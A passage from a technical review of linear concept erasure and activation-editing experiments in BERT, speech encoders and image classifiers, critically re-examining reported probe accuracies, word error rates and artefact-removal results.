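*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports a smaller removal experiment on BERT. The paper is mainly about which layers change when a network is trained further, and it uses the erasure results only as supporting evidence. Billa used LEACE to remove one direction for each of three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers. The concepts were negation, sentiment, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), of which only negation is grammatical.

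Billa measured how much closer together erasure brings minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in little besides the concept. Erasing negation reduced the distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and 9.9% at layer 11. The reduction for sentiment rose from 2.6% at layer 3 to 7.2% at layer 9, and for entailment from 0.1% to 3.9%. The random controls were matched in energy, which normally means the squared length that an edit removes, and this is stricter than matching the number of directions. The controls changed the distances by less than 1% at the four layers with published figures.

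The erased directions carry some of the difference between the pairs, and more of it in the later layers, but at least 90% of the distance remained in every published case. Billa also describes a positive score as a sign that the direction carries information relevant to behaviour, but a distance between two activations is not enough to establish that.

Separate tests checked whether each erasure affected the tasks it should and left the others alone. Eight of the 11 checks passed. The three failures were these:

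- Erasing negation did not lower accuracy on filling in "not" or "never" in template sentences. Billa's explanation is that the task is too easy, with a starting accuracy of 96.3%. A score that high has plenty of room to fall, so it seems more likely that BERT can do the task without the erased direction.
- On a task that compares sentence pairs, erasing negation improved the results on average across the deeper layers. At layer 6 it lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.
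- Erasing entailment changed the activations more than the check allowed. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.95. Billa reports that three layers fell below it but lists values of 0.941, 0.953 and 0.964, so only layer 3 did.

The second failure is a reminder that the same concept can have opposite effects at different layers, which an average hides.

### Activations that match no sentence

Removing grammatical number, like removing part of speech, is meant to put the model in a state that no sentence produces. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, contrast this with changing a noun from singular to plural, which can be done in the text itself by replacing "boy" with "boys".

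They raise the point to explain why two linear removal methods, INLP and RLACE, scored poorly at erasing grammatical number. They trained probes on unedited BERT activations and applied them without retraining to edited ones. An erasure counts as complete if the probe gives singular and plural equal probability. In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness and RLACE scored 0.30. Both scored 0.78 for selectivity, which here means leaving the grammatical number of another noun in the sentence unchanged. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation over to the opposite number, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

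A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe gave one of the two answers a probability of about 83% on average. The score ignores whether the favoured answer was correct, so it doesn't show that information about grammatical number survived. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes fail because they weren't trained on activations like the erased ones, whereas AlterRep's activations are closer to those of real plurals or singulars. A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that INLP may not have removed all the information about number. The researchers chose each method's strength to best balance completeness and selectivity, and INLP removed only eight directions at that setting.

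If the erased activations differ from those a probe was trained on, they may also differ from those BERT's later layers were trained on. None of these studies checked this, though it would be easy to save the later activations and compute, for example, their Mahalanobis distance from ordinary ones. The recovery results can't show whether the later activations are ordinary, because a refitted probe can succeed even on activations that are very different from ordinary ones.

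## Speech encoders: removing gender and speaker information

A speech encoder divides a recording into short frames, typically one every 20 milliseconds, and computes an activation for each frame at every layer. When it transcribes speech, researchers score it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript of a sentence whoever says it, but it may still use information about the speaker to do so. For instance, men's and women's vowels have different resonant frequencies, and a network that encodes the speaker's gender could correct for this difference.

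### Gender returns within one layer

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, erased gender information from two speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They fitted a LEACE eraser after each layer, much as concept scrubbing does in language models. Because there are two gender labels, each eraser removes a single direction.

Each layer had two probes, one trained on its input, which the previous eraser had already cleaned, and one trained on its output. Both probes used a recording's activations averaged over all its frames. Comparing the two probes can therefore support a claim that the layer recovered erased information.

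The reported layer-by-layer results cover only Wav2Vec2. After the erasure, linear probes could not predict gender from the layers' inputs, but they could predict it from the early layers' outputs almost as well as before. A single early transformer layer was therefore enough to undo most of the erasure. The last two layers did not restore gender information.

A layer could bring gender back in two ways. The erased input may still encode gender in a nonlinear form, which the layer makes linear. Alternatively, the layer may extract something that an ordinary classifier could not. To distinguish these, Krishnan and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe on the erased input. If that probe can predict gender, nonlinear information about it survived the erasure. If the probe fails where the layer succeeds, the recovery must depend on the layer's own capacity.

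A probe that reads averages over a recording can miss speaker information that the next layer can use, because that layer receives the individual frames. Suppose that along some direction one speaker's frames alternate between 1 and −1, while another speaker's frames all stay at 0. Both recordings average 0, so no probe on the averages, even a nonlinear one, can tell them apart. If the next layer takes the absolute value of each frame, the averages become 1 and 0. A nonlinear probe on averages can therefore show that some speaker information remains, but its failure to find any doesn't prove that all of it was removed.

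In the final layers, most of the gender information is in the first and last frames of a recording, which Krishnan and colleagues say explains why it is easy to erase there. In the early layers, nearly every voiced frame presumably reflects the speaker's voice, so each layer can combine faint traces from hundreds of frames.

Averaging over frames might also keep a probe from detecting gender information that a late layer restored only at the edges of a recording. A ten-second recording has 500 frames, and averaging them shrinks unrelated variation by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500) if the frames vary independently. A gender signal present in every frame keeps its full strength, but one present in only two frames shrinks by a factor of 250, so the average is about 11 times less informative than either of those frames alone.

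The late layers may also discard speaker information without any erasure. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify 40 speakers from single frames, without removing any information first. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, the probes did worse than on networks with random weights. Speaker identity is not the same as gender, but the result suggests that the last two layers might not have restored gender information even if the erasers had left plenty of it behind.

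### What the erasure costs in transcription errors

Krishnan and colleagues describe the erasure's effect on transcription as "minimal". The table gives word error rates, in percent, on a harder and an easier set of recordings.

| Recogniser | Recordings | Unedited | Gender erased | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | Harder | 23.96 | 24.18 | 0.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Easier | 2.76 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
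| HuBERT | Harder | 19.23 | 21.57 | 12% |
| HuBERT | Easier | 2.07 | 2.90 | 40% |

"Minimal" fairly describes the Wav2Vec2 results but not the HuBERT results. On the easier recordings, HuBERT made 40% more errors after the erasure. Before the erasure, it was clearly more accurate than Wav2Vec2 on these recordings, and afterwards it was slightly less accurate. The increase is easy to overlook, perhaps because in absolute terms it is 0.83 percentage points, or about eight extra errors per thousand words.

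HuBERT's error rate may have risen more because the model uses gender to recognise words, or because the edits disturbed its later layers in some way unrelated to gender. Krishnan and colleagues report no control that removes random directions, which would help to distinguish these explanations. They also don't show whether HuBERT's layers restore gender information as Wav2Vec2's do. The small effect on Wav2Vec2's error rate is hard to interpret too, because its early layers kept rebuilding gender information between erasers and could have used it.

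A smaller experiment tested whether removing information about accents makes a recogniser fairer. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) used 700 English recordings from speakers with seven accents and found eight directions in layer 3 of Wav2Vec2-base that distinguish the accents. A probe restricted to those directions identified the accent 96.3% of the time. Parekh then halved every activation's component along them and ran the remaining layers. The mean word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points.

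Parekh concludes that the accent directions overlap with features the network needs for recognising words, but these numbers only weakly support that. On recordings altered by an adversarial attack, the same edit narrowed the gap by 0.5 points, which Parekh calls well within noise, and the increase of 0.4 points on ordinary recordings is even smaller. There is no random control for the removal. Halving a component also leaves all of its information in place, because a refitted probe can compensate by doubling its weights. Parekh mentions that the edit may create off-distribution activations for later layers but does not measure this.

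Small edits to speech activations can harm performance even when the words stay readable. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applied LEACE to Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two language models that accept speech as input. Erasing text information reduced accuracy to at most 0.3% on every task. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 4.0% on news classification and 1.5% on film-review sentiment, so most of the damage came from erasing text information specifically.

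In the same paper, erasing a two-dimensional acoustic subspace unexpectedly lowered accuracy on tasks that need only the words, although in Ultravox the text remained about as readable as before. The paper infers that the edit disrupted other processing. Off-distribution activations could be the cause, both here and in HuBERT after gender erasure, but neither study measured the distribution of later activations.

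### Whether a subspace contains the whole property

An eraser can fail before any later layer has a chance to repair its work. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for checking a subspace. They split each activation into the part inside the subspace and the part that remains after removal, and train probes on both. For a subspace meant to hold gender, with profession as the other property of interest, the measures are:

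- Retention: how accurately a probe reads gender inside the subspace.
- Leakage: how accurately a probe reads gender in what remains.
- Purity: the error rate for profession inside the subspace.
- Interference: the error rate for profession in what remains.

A subspace contains gender well if retention is high and leakage is low. It is disentangled from profession if purity is high and interference is low. Removal studies usually report only leakage and interference.

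Naowarat and colleagues first tried this on BERT, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They compared LEACE with multinomial logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe whose weights define the subspace. Both gave a gender subspace with 99.3% retention. But BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, because after they removed the logistic regression subspace, a new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time. After LEACE, the figure was 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

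The results for profession show that disentanglement can be asymmetric. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace has many more dimensions than the gender subspace, so it can overlap more with gender.

For speech, they used layer 11 of HuBERT and compared phones (the individual sounds of speech, of which they distinguish 39) with speakers. Every probe reads a single frame. They divided the data into three parts:

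1. Five hours of speech from 40 speakers, for estimating the subspaces.
2. 70% of the frames from 40 other speakers, for training the probes.
3. The remaining 30% of those speakers' frames, for testing.

Earlier erasure studies often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same data, where LEACE has no leakage by construction. The three-way split tests whether the erasure also works on speakers left out of the data used to fit the eraser. The ideal rows in the table show the scores of a subspace that held everything about its own property and nothing about the other. All values are percentages.

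| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phones, LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phones, ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speakers, logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Speakers, LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers, ideal | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

LEACE found a subspace that holds most of the phone information. Removing it lowered phone accuracy from 87.8% to 29.6%, but speaker accuracy only from 79.9% to 78.8%. LEACE was much less successful at isolating speaker information. After the speaker subspace was removed, a probe still identified the right speaker out of 40 more than half the time, and it was more accurate on what remained than on the subspace itself.

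Removing either property did little harm to the other. This agrees with the geometry Mohamed and colleagues measured. They deleted the main speaker directions one by one from the average activations for each phone, and most of the variation among phones remained in every trained network they tested.

LEACE leaves some class information here because the class averages it made equal in the fitting data still differ slightly in new data. Even a slight difference can matter if each class varies little in that direction. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by (1, 0) in the fitting data, so LEACE removes the first coordinate, and by (1, 0.1) in the new data. The remaining difference of 0.1 hardly matters if the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If that standard deviation is 0.05, the averages are two standard deviations apart, and a new probe can separate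 the classes well.

Properties of speakers are especially prone to this, because the number of speakers in the sample limits the precision, however many frames each one contributes. With 20 men and 20 women, the estimated difference between the two averages has an error of about √(2/20), or 0.32, times the spread among speakers of the same gender. An eraser for gender fitted on so few speakers would probably leak gender information too.

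Speaker identity is harder still, since the test speakers are new classes and what distinguishes them may lie along directions that the first 40 speakers did not reveal. Naowarat and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the subspace from the same data they used to train the probes, which brought leakage down to 2.7%, the ideal value. They also tried estimating it from 1,172 other speakers and removing more directions:

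| Directions removed, of 768 | Speaker accuracy afterwards (%) | Phone error afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 36.6 |

Using more speakers helped, but even after 300 directions were removed, a probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker was four times the ideal value. Removing 500 of the 768 dimensions raised the phone error rate by only five points. The removed dimensions also held phone information, since a probe trained on them alone identified phones correctly about 70% of the time.

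These results come from probes refitted at the edited layer. Naowarat and colleagues did not run HuBERT's final layer on the edited activations, so the phone error rates don't show how losing 500 dimensions would affect the rest of the network. Removing a similar number of dimensions from BERT's last layer with INLP badly damaged word prediction.

The comparison of methods is still relevant to later layers. COV, another of the methods, is an orthogonal projection that removes the directions along which the activations covary with the label. In the pretrained networks, its leakage and interference matched those of LEACE to within 0.1 points for gender, profession, phones and speakers. This is expected algebraically, because both edits reduce the same set of directions to zero. A linear map can therefore convert either result into the other, and linear probes can recover the same information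 from both. The two edits differ in how far they move the activations, which can affect only the computation that follows.

### Other ways of subtracting speakers and sounds

Some methods subtract an estimate of what the speaker contributes instead of projecting out a fixed subspace. In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) used a separate network to convert each recording into a vector representing the speaker's voice. They fitted a linear regression from that vector to the layer-15 activations of the speech encoder WavLM, then subtracted the prediction from every frame. A classifier refitted after the subtraction could tell ten speakers apart with 55.7% accuracy, down from 82.3%.

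That is still far above the 10% or so expected by chance. Ruggiero and colleagues take a two-dimensional plot of the edited activations as support for speaker independence, because recordings by the same speaker no longer form visible clusters in it. But their classifier's accuracy shows that the activations can still carry speaker information when no clusters are visible. They sent the edited activations to a voice conversion system instead of WavLM's remaining layers, so this study gives no evidence about recovery either.

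Subtracting an average that depends on the label can add information about that label. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) took each frame's activation in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and subtracted the estimated average for the phoneme being spoken. In most transformer layers, this lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying phonemes from more than 70% to between 26% and 36%, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. But on the activations entering HuBERT's first transformer layer, accuracy rose from 46% to 78%.

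The extra information must come from the edit, which uses each frame's correct label to choose what to subtract. If the estimated averages are slightly wrong, the subtraction leaves a different error in the frames of each phoneme, and a probe can learn to identify the phoneme from that error. LEACE cannot add information this way because it applies the same formula to every frame without using the label.

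Here too, a mismatch between the fitting data and the test data seems to have caused much of the leakage. Huo and Dunbar left frames in which a single phoneme makes up a whole word out of the fit, to avoid removing information about words. When they included those frames, accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both networks. They edited each layer's saved activations separately and did not pass the edited activations to later layers.

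### Adding a direction and following it through the layers

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, followed an edit through the later layers of speech encoders, but they added directions instead of removing them. They wanted to know whether moving the activations of a group with a high word error rate towards those of a group with a lower one would reduce the first group's errors.

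Erasing gender makes the averages for men and women coincide, whereas adding a direction can push one group to the other's side. Addition also preserves the differences between individual speakers along that direction, which an orthogonal removal deletes. The results of adding a direction therefore can't show what later layers do after a removal, but they do show how far through the network a change along a speaker-related direction can persist.

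Bourrel and colleagues experimented on Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large, whose encoders each have 24 transformer layers. They added a direction to every frame at one layer, then applied frozen probes to the layers after it. Some directions were the difference between two groups' average activations, and others came from a probe's weights. The table shows four of their 22 selected runs. The probe column gives the share of recordings that the probe at the next layer assigned to the target group, before and after the addition.

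| Encoder | Shift | Recordings | Assigned to target group (%) | Unedited word error rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Male to female | 779 | 5.52 → 99.87 | 12.81 | −0.24 |
| HuBERT | Teens to forties | 263 | 17.87 → 98.48 | 27.62 | −0.44 |
| HuBERT | Spanish to English speakers | 36 | 2.78 → 47.22 | 11.96 | −0.68 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Male to female | 779 | 8.09 → 99.87 | 36.76 | +0.12 |

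The size of the shift did not predict the change in errors. The largest improvement came with the smallest shift, and in Wav2Vec2 a nearly complete shift came with slightly worse transcription. That worsening is a point estimate. When Bourrel and colleagues resampled the recordings 2,000 times, the error rate failed to improve in 86% of the samples, so there is a fair chance that the true effect is zero or a small improvement. Either way, the probe's classification changed for almost every man in the sample, while the transcripts barely changed. In Parekh's adversarial attacks, how far an attack moved a recording's activation along the accent subspace also had almost no correlation with how many errors it added (about 0.07).

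A frozen probe can also register a complete shift when the activations have become unlike those of either group. The probe-based directions may make this more likely. Bourrel and colleagues trained their probes on coordinates rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then divided the weights by the original standard deviations to get a direction in the activation space. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and the probe weights them equally, the direction is (0.1, 10). This lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, and a step of length 1 moves that coordinate by about ten standard deviations. Bourrel and colleagues do not report distances from natural activations, so it is unclear whether their additions moved any coordinate this far outside its usual range.

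The effect on later layers differed between encoders. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the last encoder layer, where the probe assigned 96.53% of the men's recordings to the female group, compared with 5.13% without the addition. In HuBERT, the average probability of the older age group was still 0.70 at the last layer, up from 0.32. In Wav2Vec2, the shift had almost disappeared by the last layer, where the probe assigned 40.56% of the men's recordings to the female group with the addition and 39.67% without it.

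The last probe misclassified about 40% of the men even in the unedited network, so its results are weak evidence that Wav2Vec2's later layers repaired the edit. The change may have survived along directions that this probe doesn't use. Measuring the L2 distance between the edited and unedited activations at each layer would show whether the edit had died out. Bourrel and colleagues also did not add random directions of the same length. If those faded just as quickly, the fading would be a general property of Wav2Vec2's later layers and not a response to gender.

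## Image classifiers: projecting out a misleading visual cue

An image classifier can learn to rely on a misleading cue, called an artefact, that merely accompanies the right answer. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of skin-cancer detectors that treated a plaster as evidence against melanoma, because plasters appeared only next to benign marks in the training photographs. Retraining the network on cleaner data takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead project the artefact out of a hidden layer while the network runs.

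### The method and its two assumptions

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, proposed the standard version, projective class artefact compensation. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) It works as follows:

1. Run images with and without the artefact through the network, and save their activations at one layer.
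2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the artefact's direction v.
3. Average the activations of the artefact-free images to get a reference point z.
4. For every new image, replace the activation x with x′ = x − vvᵀ(x − z), and run the remaining layers.

A direction like v, meant to point from images without a concept to images with it, is called a concept activation vector. The edit is the mean-preserving projection, except that the mean is computed only over artefact-free images. It therefore gives an image with a plaster the average component along v of images without one.

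The method assumes that adding the artefact to an image moves its activation along v. It also assumes that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If both hold, all artefact-free images have about the same component along v, and the edit leaves them almost unchanged.

Bareeva and colleagues use a small network that classifies points in three dimensions to show what happens when the second assumption fails. Clean points of class 1 cluster around (0, 8, 0) and those of class 2 around (6, 1, 1). Two artefacts in class 1 move its points to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). The second artefact lowers the second coordinate from 8 to 1, and the two classes differ most in that coordinate. Projecting out both artefacts pushed many class 2 points across the decision boundary.

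The edited points are also off-distribution. If z is the average of the clean class 1 points, the centre of class 2 moves to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). That is more than five standard deviations from the centre of any group in the data.

### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

The first assumption often fails because training a classifier finds the weights that best separate two groups, and these may not point in the direction the artefact moves activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the weight vector a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. The two differ when unrelated features vary along with the artefact's coordinates.

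Suppose a layer has two coordinates, (s + a, s), where s measures skin tone and a is 1 if there is a plaster and 0 otherwise. Adding a plaster moves the activation along (1, 0). But skin tone also affects the first coordinate, so the best classifier for plasters subtracts the second to cancel it, giving weights along (1, −1).

Projecting out the classifier's direction turns (s + a, s) into (s + a/2, s + a/2). Half of the plaster's effect, a, stays in the first coordinate, and the other half moves to the second, which plasters did not affect before. A later unit that uses only the second coordinate would therefore start responding to plasters.

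Projecting out (1, 0) instead removes the plaster completely, but it also removes the first coordinate's information about skin tone. LEACE keeps that information, as in the earlier four-point example, because it measures the plaster with the weights (1, −1) but subtracts it along (1, 0).

With two groups of images, the pattern is the difference between their average activations, which is the direction that mean projection removes. Pahde and colleagues compared this direction with the weights of a support vector machine trained on activations from VGG16, a convolutional network (one that computes activations for a grid of positions in the image). They used three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, and measure how each image's activations changed. At all 13 convolutional layers, the difference in averages was closer to the measured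 change, while the support vector machine's weights separated the groups better.

The scale of the coordinates also matters. If the artefact's coordinate takes values a thousand times larger than the others, a tiny weight on it is enough for classification, so the weight vector points mostly along other coordinates. Rescaling the coordinates before training reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

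Bareeva and colleagues tested an artificial artefact, a green box inserted into pictures of cartoon birds. In ResNet18, another convolutional network, the average cosine between the estimated direction and the actual movement was 0.10 when the direction came from the classifier's weights and 0.82 when it came from the difference in averages. An orthogonal projection removes 1% of the movement's squared length at a cosine of 0.10 and about two thirds at 0.82.

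They estimated these directions from pairs of images that differed only in the box. Such pairs are rarely available in practice. With ordinary training images, the cosines fell to 0.04 and 0.56. For plasters and pen marks in skin photographs, both methods gave cosines between −0.08 and 0.08 in EfficientNet-B0, so projecting out those directions would barely affect how the network represents the artefacts. Even the paired images are an imperfect reference, because the green box can hide part of the bird's beak.

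### Whether other features are at right angles

To test the second assumption, Bareeva and colleagues used the more accurate directions, from differences in averages over paired images. They had three datasets:

- Backdoor: two classes of cartoon birds. They added the green box to a third of the class 0 training pictures and relabelled those as class 1, so that the networks learned to answer "class 1" whenever they saw the box.
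- Shortcut: ten classes of cartoon birds, with up to ten background objects that appeared only in class 0 pictures, in half of them.
- ISIC2019: 25,331 skin photographs with eight diagnoses. Plasters, pen marks and light reflections are more common with some diagnoses than with others.

The artefact directions were far from orthogonal to other features. For the shortcut data in EfficientNet-B0, 36 of the 100 cosines between the ten artefact directions and the average directions of the ten classes were larger than 0.5 in absolute value. The largest was 0.90, and in that case removing that artefact direction leaves the class direction with only 19% of its squared length.

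The activations along v show where the overlap comes from. In ResNet18, the activations for clean class 1 birds extended far along the green box's direction, presumably because the network had learned to associate the box with class 1. Resetting that component therefore makes these birds look more like class 0. In the skin photographs, the activations for pale skin and white patches extended along the direction for reflections. These are direct measurements, but of unedited activations at the layer where the edit takes place.

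Even a perfectly estimated direction may be misleading for one class and useful for another. For example, a network shouldn't rely on the stripes on a hurdle to recognise a horse, but it needs stripes to recognise a zebra. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found a less obvious case in ResNet-50, where one of the ten directions they extracted from pictures of beagles favours the answer "English foxhound" over "beagle".

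### What removal does to accuracy

Bareeva and colleagues then compared removing the artefacts from every image with removing them only from images where a detector finds them, which they call reactive correction. The detector is a linear classifier on the same layer's activations, and it was right on 89–100% of held-out images. The table gives the percentage of artefact-free images that each network classified correctly.

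| Dataset | Network | Unedited | Removal from every image | Removal where detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor | VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 95.2 |
| Backdoor | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Shortcut | ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 92.6 |
| Shortcut | VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 87.6 |
| Shortcut | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
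| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| ISIC2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 83.5 |

Applying the edit to every image lowered accuracy by 8 to 90 percentage points, and using the detector recovered most of the loss. Accuracy fell most on the shortcut data, where the edit removes ten directions at once.

Five of the results in the fourth column are exactly what a network would score by giving every image the same answer. EfficientNet-B0, for example, still got 51.5% of the skin photographs right, but its F1 score, which gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones, was only 8.5%. The other four results are both ResNet18 rows for the bird data, VGG16 on the backdoor data and EfficientNet-B0 on the shortcut data.

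The method's improvement on images that do contain the artefact may therefore show only that the detector works, not that the edit let the network recognise the bird. Unedited, ResNet18 correctly classified only 12.1% of birds with a green box. Removing the direction for every image raised this to 100%, and removing it only where the artefact was detected raised it to 97.0%. But every bird with a box belongs to class 0, and the scores imply that the edited network outputs class 0 for every image.

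In VGG16, removing the direction pushed every image towards class 1 instead. Removing it from every image reduced accuracy on birds with a box from 27.3% to zero, and removing it only from images the detector flagged reduced it to 3.0%. So the detector preserved accuracy on clean images, but the backdoor still worked.

A fairer test uses skin photographs of all diagnoses, with a reflection added to each one. Removing the direction only where the artefact was detected changed accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2% in ResNet18, from 20.1% to 27.6% in VGG16 and from 57.9% to 59.8% in EfficientNet-B0. Removing it only when the network predicted a diagnosis that tends to occur with the artefact raised accuracy to 59.5%, 47.7% and 65.7% respectively. On the backdoor data, however, the equivalent condition left ResNet18 at 40.1% accuracy on clean images, because every real class 1 bird meets it.

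Bareeva and colleagues also measured how much each pixel contributed to each network's answer. In ResNet18, the green box's share of the contribution fell from 28.6% to 18.0% when the direction was removed only for images where the box was detected. By this measure, the network still relied considerably on the box, and they acknowledge that removing one direction may not be enough.

All of these results are task performance or attribution scores. They also provide little evidence about how later layers respond, because the edit comes after the last convolutional layer. In standard versions of ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, an average over image positions and one linear layer follow, and little else. Anders and colleagues show that when only a linear function wᵀx + b follows, the edit is equivalent to replacing w with w − v(vᵀw) and adjusting b, so no later computation could repair or amplify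 it.

### When a decision can no longer be undone locally

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, edited the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, one layer at a time. They replaced activations instead of projecting out a direction. For each layer, they ran the network on an image and on a copy without the cue, then replaced the original's activations in the cue's part of the image with those from the copy. The remaining layers ran as usual.

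Their main datasets were Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds has pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have a water background. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and an extra object next to the car.

They measure how much of the cue's effect an edit undoes by dividing the edit's effect on the score of the originally predicted class by the effect of removing the cue from the image itself. If changing the background lowers the score by 4 and the edit at some layer lowers it by 3, the ratio is 0.75. They say a cue has locked in when this ratio stays at 0.2 or below for three consecutive layers.

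Lock-in occurred for 86–93% of the image and cue combinations, at a median of 57–66% of the way through the network. In 80–89% of the cases where the cue's effect on the activations spread beyond its own part of the image and lock-in also occurred, the spread came first. The median depth of lock-in across the four combinations of dataset and network depends on the threshold used to define it, and is 62% with a threshold of 0.2, 69% with 0.1 and 56% with 0.3.

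Lock-in means that an edit confined to the cue's original location can no longer reverse the decision, though other edits might. Replacing a larger area delayed lock-in, as expected if the information had spread to neighbouring positions. Some loss of control is also inevitable in the vision transformer. A standard ViT-B/16 makes its decision from a class token, an extra token that corresponds to no part of the image, and Wang and Lu never replace that token. Changing the image tokens after the last block therefore cannot affect the answer.

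Still, the depth of lock-in predicts how well another edit works. Wang and Lu trained a small module to reconstruct the cue-free activations from their surroundings, so the network doesn't need a cue-free copy of the image. The network classified 94.1% of images correctly when they applied the module one layer before lock-in began, and 89.2% when they applied it one layer after. Their full method, Evidence Reset, adds a second module that predicts the best layer to edit for each image.

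### Comparing the reset with concept erasure

Wang and Lu also compared Evidence Reset with INLP and LEACE, using the same classifiers and images. They fitted the erasers to the background or object label, on data balanced so that this label was not correlated with the bird or car class. For each combination of dataset and network, they used validation data to choose one layer for the erasure.

In the table, "cue probe" is the accuracy of a refitted linear probe that reads the cue from the activations just before the final classification, where chance is 50%. "Worst-group accuracy" is the accuracy on the hardest combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. "Residual" is the distance between the edited network's predicted probabilities and those for the cue-free copy, as a fraction of the distance without any edit.

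| Edit | Cue probe (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 61.8 | 1.00 |
| INLP, cue's region | 51.8 | 81.8 | 0.31 |
| LEACE, cue's region | 50.9 | 82.6 | 0.28 |
| LEACE, whole image | 50.4 | 82.1 | 0.27 |
| Activations from the cue-free copy, one layer for all images | 55.2 | 84.2 | 0.19 |
| Reset, one layer for all images | 57.0 | 82.7 | 0.29 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7 | 85.6 | 0.16 |

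In BERT and Wav2Vec2, later layers restored much of what an early erasure had removed. But in the image classifiers, a probe at the end of the network detected almost no trace of the cue, even when LEACE had edited only the cue's own region. This is surprising, given how far the cue's effects spread. If the chosen layers were late, few layers remained to restore the cue.

Wang and Lu interpret the residual of 0.27–0.31 as influence that the cue keeps after linear erasure, perhaps in nonlinear form or at other positions. That may be partly right, but the measure puts erasure at a disadvantage. For background cues, the "cue-free" copy shows the opposite background, so a bird on land reappears on water. LEACE makes the two backgrounds linearly indistinguishable but doesn't switch one for the other, so even a perfect erasure could leave a residual. The reset module, by contrast, is trained to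 match the prediction for the copy. Damage to other features would also raise the residual, and the comparison doesn't include removing random directions, which would help show by how much.

Evidence Reset's advantage over LEACE seems to come mostly from choosing a layer for each image. When it used the same layer for all images, it did about as well as LEACE on worst-group accuracy and the residual. Wang and Lu did not test LEACE with a layer chosen for each image.

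None of these image studies measured whether the later activations stayed close to their natural distribution. Wang and Lu prefer replacing activations with those from a matching image to setting them to zero, because zeros may be off-distribution, but they did not check whether their own edits avoided this problem. After a replacement in Waterbirds, the next layer receives activations from a water background around a bird whose activations may already reflect land. Each part comes from a real image, but the combination may never occur naturally.

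## Vision transformers: removing depth and galaxy size from the activations

After LEACE erased a cue at one layer of the image classifiers that Wang and Lu edited, a probe near the end of the network found almost no trace of the cue. Two other experiments from 2026 each followed one property through the layers of a vision transformer, with different results. One tracked the distance from the camera to each part of a room, and the other tracked how large a galaxy looks.

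### Removing the direction that a depth probe reads

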